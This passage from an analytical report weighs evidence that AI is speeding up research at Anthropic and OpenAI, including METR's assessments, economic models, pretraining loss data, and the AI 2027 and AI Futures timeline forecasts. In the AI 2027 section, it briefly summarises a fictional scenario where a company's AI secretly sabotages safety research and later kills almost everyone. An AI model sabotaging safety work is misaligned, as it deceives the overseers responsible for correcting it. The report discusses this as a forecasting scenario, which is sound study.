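The remaining tasks had other problems. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, raises the overall speed-up from 6% to 20% by giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that were probably missing. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a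 large effect. Nobody can recover the true figure from this trial, because the tasks that matter most are missing.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but those who most dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join.

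### How far to trust people's own estimates

When trials fail, companies can ask their staff how much AI helps, but the 2025 trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their median estimate of a fourfold gain would shrink to about 2.7. Their error could be smaller, because they use much stronger tools and have more experience with them. It could also be larger, because they now do many tasks they would never have attempted by hand, and so can't remember how long those tasks took without AI.

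In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

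METR's second trial probably underestimated AI's benefit because it lost the most enthusiastic users, while surveys may exaggerate it. These errors don't neatly cancel out, so the range of plausible estimates is wide, and a forecaster can defend either a modest or a large speed-up by choosing which kind of evidence to trust.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour job coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour instead of five hours, but the other work still takes five. The whole job takes 5.5 hours, which is 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. If coding made up 90% of the job, the same improvement would make the job 5.3 times faster.

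This example assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. When coding takes much less time, people may instead write more code and run experiments they would once have skipped. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the benefit using Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

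Kwa's simplest formula is U = M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increases, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which a researcher's total output increases as a result. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding.

He then varied the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between coding and a researcher's other work.

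| σ | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

The result barely changes because Kwa starts from the amount of code people actually wrote. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so only an enormous increase in speed can explain the eightfold output. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller increase is enough. The fixed mix in the ten-hour example could not explain the eightfold output, since nobody would have a reason to write more than twice as much code.

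The answer depends much more on β, which Kwa set at one half because people he asked found that reasonable. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the formula would give a 1.9-fold increase in output, compared with 4.3-fold at 70%. Kwa also considered a case in which AI helps less with the most important code, which lowered the result to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

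The most serious objection is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the amount of useful code has risen about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2.

People also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. Some researchers may write extra code because it has become more fun. Anthropic's total may also include a lot of code for its products, which can earn money without advancing research. If the new code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of it were worthless, the eightfold increase would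 fall to 2.7-fold, and the simple formula would give researchers a gain of about 1.6.

Kwa thinks that such effects would have to be very large to bring the gain below 2, and that help with other work could push it higher. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His analysis makes a substantial speed-up plausible, but Anthropic would have to examine samples of its old and new code to determine its size. It is also unclear whether growth in code output per person is speeding up or slowing down. Output was 2.5 times the earlier level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. It more than doubled in one quarter and rose by 38% in the next, but two changes are too few to establish a trend.

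Faster researchers still need computing capacity for their experiments. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that, if computing capacity stays the same, the pace of progress rises roughly with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Making researchers 2.8 times as fast would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require researchers to be 3.5 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic made that statement seven months before METR's estimate of a doubling.

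## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both improved their models much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, according to internal evidence made public in November. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records, and OpenAI published a record of its own. This evidence bears more directly on a takeoff than public benchmarks do, because AI already does part of the research at both companies. It is less clear how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

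### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any change was due to AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

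Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers "well-specified" tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) defines these as tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

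The team learned when each of Anthropic's unreleased models became available to most employees, though it did not ask to try the models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful information in the assessment. A model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released. Anyone who tracks only public releases will therefore date some advances too late and miss others.

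### How the benchmark scores imply a doubling

The published part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Later rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
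| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic would have made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year at 1.9 times the old rate, but only about 13 months' worth at 1.1 times, which would hardly count as an acceleration.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks. The newest models solve nearly all the easier tasks, so the gap between two of these models depends on how much harder the remaining tasks are, which nobody can observe directly. Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

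METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the true speed-up smaller than 1.9. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rate look faster.

Newer, unreleased internal models continued along the steeper trend, which makes it less plausible that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off leap and the underlying pace never changed. The public models alone could support that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

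On this evidence alone, a doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but a much smaller speed-up would also fit. METR had further evidence for its conclusion, most of which it could not publish.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

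The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without it, outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration or for expecting no serious bottleneck in the coming year. They also can't compare AECI with the other measures METR saw. Full publication might not settle these questions, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

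Some facts about the process also affect how far to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

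Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In an August report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

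The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for the research itself, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

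### How much faster the researchers must be

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic's staff were divided. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

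AI mostly helps people do research at Anthropic and does not yet replace them. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of this effect. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her estimate has three steps:

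1. A model's capability depends on both software and training compute. If only software speeds up, software progress must run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (This corresponds to software having supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. With half, 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.) Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Software progress depends on both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress is the square root of the researchers' speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 in software therefore requires one of about 4 to 9 in the researchers.
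3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers must keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the speed-up needed now is about 10.

She compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth much more than ten times as many staff, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work.

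These steps magnify any error in the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, applying Cotra's first two steps to those figures gives a speed-up for researchers of 2 to 25 times. Kwa's estimate of a speed-up for researchers of about 2.5 times, based on code output in the spring, would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

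Cotra notes that her figure is close to the speed-up of about 12 that staff reported. But those reports come from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. People often misjudge how much AI helps them. The comparison also requires everyone to mean the same thing by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold speed-up as one that is as useful as having every employee work four hours in each hour, including in meetings. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was then providing even that much. An employee who finishes a coding task 12 times faster could vote for 12 while falling far short of that standard.

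### How much credit computing deserves

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's computing for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this computing probably grew faster. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, extra computing to test them becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to provide it. He argues that accounting for this faster growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

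He uses a model from Greenblatt, S = L^0.55 × C^0.45, where S is the speed of software progress, L is the amount of research labour, including the work AI does, and C is the computing used for research. Each is measured relative to what it would have been without the acceleration.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If the price of computing stays constant, the company gets the best return by also using K times as much computing. Progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Going by the exponents, AI accounts for 55% of the speedup and the added computing for 45%.

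Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for research computing and 20% for everything else. If software progress doubled, AI would account for a factor of 1.36, computing for 1.28 and everything else for 1.15, which multiply to 2. Researchers would need to be only about 1.7 times as productive, compared with about 2.7 times if the same 80% had to be explained without the extra computing.

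METR's findings are consistent with this explanation. The team ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also use compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next year, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can supply more.

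The argument depends heavily on assuming a constant price for computing. To get more research computing, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each additional chip may cost more. The following table uses the same model, except that the price of extra computing rises by a fixed percentage whenever the amount doubles.

| Rise in price with each doubling | AI's share of what AI and computing explain together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
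|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

AI's share of the whole acceleration reaches half if the price rises by only about 15% per doubling. Tadepalli emphasises the last row, where the price rises two and a half times per doubling, because AI needs roughly that rise to get 80% of the credit it shares with computing. He is right that such a rise seems extreme, but his claim that AI's share is below half would be false with a much smaller one, and Barlark reports that he considers a constant price unlikely.

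Anthropic might also have been slow to move computing into research. AI would deserve 80% of the shared credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, since AI companies constantly think about how to allocate computing. This is a sensible inference from incentives rather than a measurement. Research computing was already growing before the acceleration, and only growth above the old trend could have contributed to the speed-up. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing how much computing it used for experiments in each quarter. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three things the company proposes to report.

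METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra computing because AI had made it worth buying, neither contribution would have occurred without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what happens next, because better software can supply more AI labour but not more chips. In his model, a tenfold increase in research labour makes progress ten times as fast if computing also grows tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast if computing stays on its old trend. He therefore favours regulation that restricts research computing.

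The split also matters for Anthropic's policy, which Cotra says defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Tadepalli's analysis makes it harder to judge whether the condition about cause is met, though AI would be the largest single cause even at a 44% share.

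### Anthropic's figures for Claude's work

Anthropic has published several other figures on how much research its model Claude does. They come from very different kinds of measurement.

| Figure | Period | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Over 45 times as much code per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per day, compared with 2024 |
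| Claude wrote over 90% of the code | September 2026 | Claude's share of code contributions |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where the company warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The second and third come from the company's October filing, as Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

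The filing's two figures are hard to reconcile. If each engineer's output was 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times what each engineer produced in 2024. People are unlikely to be writing that much more code themselves. Claude's share may be closer to 98%, or the remaining 10% may include code from other automated tools.

Code output also seems to have grown much faster than research. Under Kwa's simple formula, if researchers originally spent half their time coding, a 45-fold increase in code implies a 6.7-fold increase in a researcher's output. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, software progress would then be almost three times as fast, even without extra computing power. METR's central estimate for overall progress is lower. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so a near-tripling in the speed of software progress could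 be consistent with a doubling overall. Much of the new code may also have little value for research.

The 26% figure comes closer to measuring whether AI is taking over research. According to Anthropic's September post, it was under 1% in February, and Claude did the work under human supervision. But Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work a model had led, and they may share that model's blind spots. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

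Two measurements are too few to show when Claude will lead most of the research. If its share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If instead the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep multiplying at the same rate, its share will be about 92% by then. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and that research may be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

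Anthropic also reports a test in which each new model has to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 brought the code to roughly 3 times its original speed in May 2025 and Mythos Preview brought it to about 52 times in April 2026, though nobody has audited Anthropic's figures. Code that engineers have already optimised leaves far less room for such gains.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

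OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, the loss is about 2.1, and at one in four it is about 1.4. Perplexity expresses the loss as an equivalent number of equally likely options, here eight and four.

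On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its base models' loss on internal company code that they had not seen in training. In its post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company suggested that AI could conceivably produce a rapid surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

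That is surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing used to train it, suggest that progress should slow at a company whose computing grows at a steady exponential rate. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of the loss that training can still remove. If that removable loss starts at 1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the last.

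Loss falling seven times faster does not mean research is seven times faster. Suppose better methods and more computing together had been worth a tenfold increase in computing every year. On an unchanged scaling curve, a sevenfold faster fall would require the equivalent of at least a ten-million-fold increase every year. More plausibly, OpenAI found methods that changed the curve, or used training data that more closely resembled its own code. If the test included recent AI-written code, that code might also be easier for a similar model to predict.

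A December 2025 paper was sceptical because no such break had appeared in the trend. That argument no longer works, at least for OpenAI. The break also makes it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic is only a quirk of AECI, since OpenAI found an acceleration at about the same time using a completely different measure. But the speed at which loss falls can't be used to determine how much of the improvement came from AI, human researchers or larger training runs.

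### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra writes in her post's subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She reasons that better AI will speed up the researchers further, which will bring still better AI even sooner. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment.

A simplified calculation shows how much the strength of this feedback matters. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its historical rate, and the pace doubles again each time AI advances by a certain amount. The table gives that amount in years of progress at the historical rate.

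| Progress needed to double the pace again | Time to make ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 year's worth | 0.7 years |
| 2 years' worth | 1.4 years |
| 4 years' worth | 2.4 years |
| The pace never doubles again | 5 years |

All four rows start from METR's estimated doubling. The first row describes a sudden takeoff, if ten years' worth of progress is enough to reach superintelligence, and the last describes fast but steady progress. The first three also assume that the feedback stays at full strength, although ideas may get harder to find and there may be too few chips for experiments.

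METR's main benchmark figure compares the average rates before and after October 2025, so it supports a single change of pace, whereas compounding would require the pace to keep rising. If the pace had already doubled by the end of 2025, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress without a second doubling, which counts against the first row. But if the pace rose gradually during the year, the same average would be consistent with a pace that is now well above double the earlier one and still rising.

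METR's account of the causes somewhat supports the idea that AI's contribution is growing. Other factors mattered more in late 2025, but the faster pace continued as AI became the main cause. By Cotra's reasoning, AI must also have made researchers steadily more productive just to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. However, the pace could stay doubled for years if each gain in productivity only made up for harder problems.

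A better reason to expect further acceleration is that METR found no obvious obstacle to it over the next year, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase in research speed METR considered. This matters because a company with enough chips for progress at three times the old rate might still have too few for progress at ten times that rate.

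The data from both companies are strong evidence of a recent acceleration, but they don't establish that it will compound. More measurements would help, ideally reported with the amount of computing used for research, but they would take time because a company produces only a few leading models a year. After a year of data, METR's interval for Anthropic still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. If the first row of the table is correct, AI would make ten years' worth of progress before another year of measurements could confirm it.

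## Dated scenarios and forecasting models

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public attempt to put a date on a takeoff. Since April 2025 it has published a month-by-month scenario, two generations of forecasting model and a series of revisions. Its forecasts have moved by years in both directions, partly because of new evidence and partly because the group changed its methods.

### The AI 2027 scenario

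Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, software research moves 1.5 times as fast with AI as it would without it. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. China steals the company's leading model, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. AI then takes over the rest of the research and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

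The story has two endings. OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one, the race continues, AI and robots build a new industrial economy in 2028, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method of development, which works.

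The year in *AI 2027* began as one forecaster's judgement, and the published modelling came later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. When the group began writing in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI as capable as the scenario describes. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The group produced its numerical forecasts of timelines and takeoff late in the project. These forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland says they mostly explained the authors' reasoning.

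The authors' medians were later than their most likely year, 2027. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go, but they thought a concrete story would expose questions that a vague one would hide. However, each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The political details may be especially unreliable. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up well, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

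### The curve behind the original date

The AI 2027 scenario came with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The model's best-known critic is a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objects mainly to the shape of a curve in the model.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. This was 15 minutes in early 2025, and the forecasters assumed the next doubling would take 4.5 months. In some simulations every later doubling also took 4.5 months, while in others each took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years and a colleague chose 1.5 months.

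If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The table shows the time needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Time with equal doublings | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
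|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

As titotal pointed out, the accelerating curve predicts a superhuman coder within four years even if today's AI can only manage tasks lasting nanoseconds. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That deals with the nanosecond example, but the first two rows show how much still depends on the curve. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which adds 28 months with equal doublings and only 8 months with shrinking ones.

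Past data aren't enough to identify the right curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The group agreed that many curves fit the data and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

One of those arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth could never reach. The other is that very long projects depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to handle a one-year project may need little more to handle a two-year one. titotal doubted the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but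 it doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential. The group accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though it considers this unlikely.

Lifland tried to estimate the acceleration by judging how hard different doublings would be, without first working out what his answers implied. His judgements implied that each doubling would be 7% easier than the last for tasks lasting hours to weeks, and 30% easier for tasks lasting weeks to years. The group's next model used a median of 8%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and inputs grow steadily, the horizon becomes infinite after about 64 months at 7%, 56 months at 8% and 15 months at 30%. The group rejected 30% as a general rate because it fitted past data poorly and seemed too fast compared with other trends.

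titotal also found errors. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it about 8.5 times as fast. Because of a mistake in the code, the speed-up halfway between them was 3.1 when Lifland had intended 1.9. Correcting this alone moved the median nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, with a few of the group's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A widely shared graph had not come from the model at all, and it contained a separate mistake. The group apologised for the graph and paid each critic $500.

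titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The group replied that some decisions depend on a forecast whether or not anyone writes it down. Someone who starts law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. This is a good defence of making forecasts, and a flawed model can help people see which assumptions matter. But it does not justify much confidence in a particular year when one coding mistake was worth nine months.

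### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model of AI timelines and takeoff. Its main inputs are an AI company's computing capacity and its number of human researchers. The model uses these to estimate software progress, then multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute". Doubling both software efficiency and training compute therefore raises effective compute fourfold.

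The calculation then has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time horizons as effective compute grows, until they reach the length that a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder (AC) would need. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up research along the way, and for doublings that get easier or harder.
2. **Automating research taste.** The AC can set up experiments quickly, but chips to run them on are still scarce, so progress depends on research taste. If AI chose experiments that were twice as informative, the same chips would produce twice as much progress. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
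3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. The model follows it to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence.

Progress in the last stage can keep accelerating through taste alone if AI's taste improves faster than good experiments get harder to find. With median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed instead takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time. Even when the doublings slow down, growth in computing capacity can still lead to superintelligence. After adjusting the results by judgement, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

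In effect, the group runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing every uncertain quantity from a range and recording the resulting dates. Only some of those ranges come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether an AC would need an 80% time horizon of one month or of 100 years. To estimate how fast research taste improves, the group looked at how quickly AI had gone from weak to strong human performance on other measures, but progress on those may be a poor guide to progress in choosing experiments.

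The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the growth curve. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching from accelerating to exponential growth in time horizons delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. The exponential version gave 2030 if he also assumed that the faster growth since 2024 would continue.

In December, Lifland set his median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. Their published dates are therefore personal forecasts based partly on the model.

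### Revisions before November 2026

The new model gave later dates than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, or from September 2028 if the old model used exponential growth. The group attributes the five-year change to four causes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI contributes less to research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
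| Updated settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing capacity and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing capacity as well as labour | 1 year |

Most of this delay came from better modelling. For example, the old version did not account for software improvements tending to get harder to find. The authors said that these changes had affected their views more than new evidence had. Their own medians moved less than the model's, since both authors had already expected a superhuman coder later than the scenario's date.

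The next table shows the personal medians. The superhuman coder and the AC are similar but not identical, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

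In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. METR had enlarged its test, and the newest models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Their median forecasts for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo also made a more subjective change. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this brings his forecast forward by about six months, or less if the doublings are getting shorter. So perhaps a third of his 18-month revision came from changing what he thought an AC required, although a real improvement in AI prompted that change.

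By August, Lifland and colleagues had added two more ways to estimate the AC's arrival, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method extrapolates the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an AC would provide an uplift of 20. In this simple version, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and puts the AC's arrival in May 2028.

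Estimates of present uplift varied widely, as did the resulting dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | AC arrives, if the gain doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from METR's trial | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

The three methods in the full model gave similar dates for the AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate models would provide, because the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute an AC needs. The authors also reached very different forecasts by using different settings in the same model. Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

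### How the scenario's predictions have held up

The group has also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each numerical prediction with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of events were on schedule.

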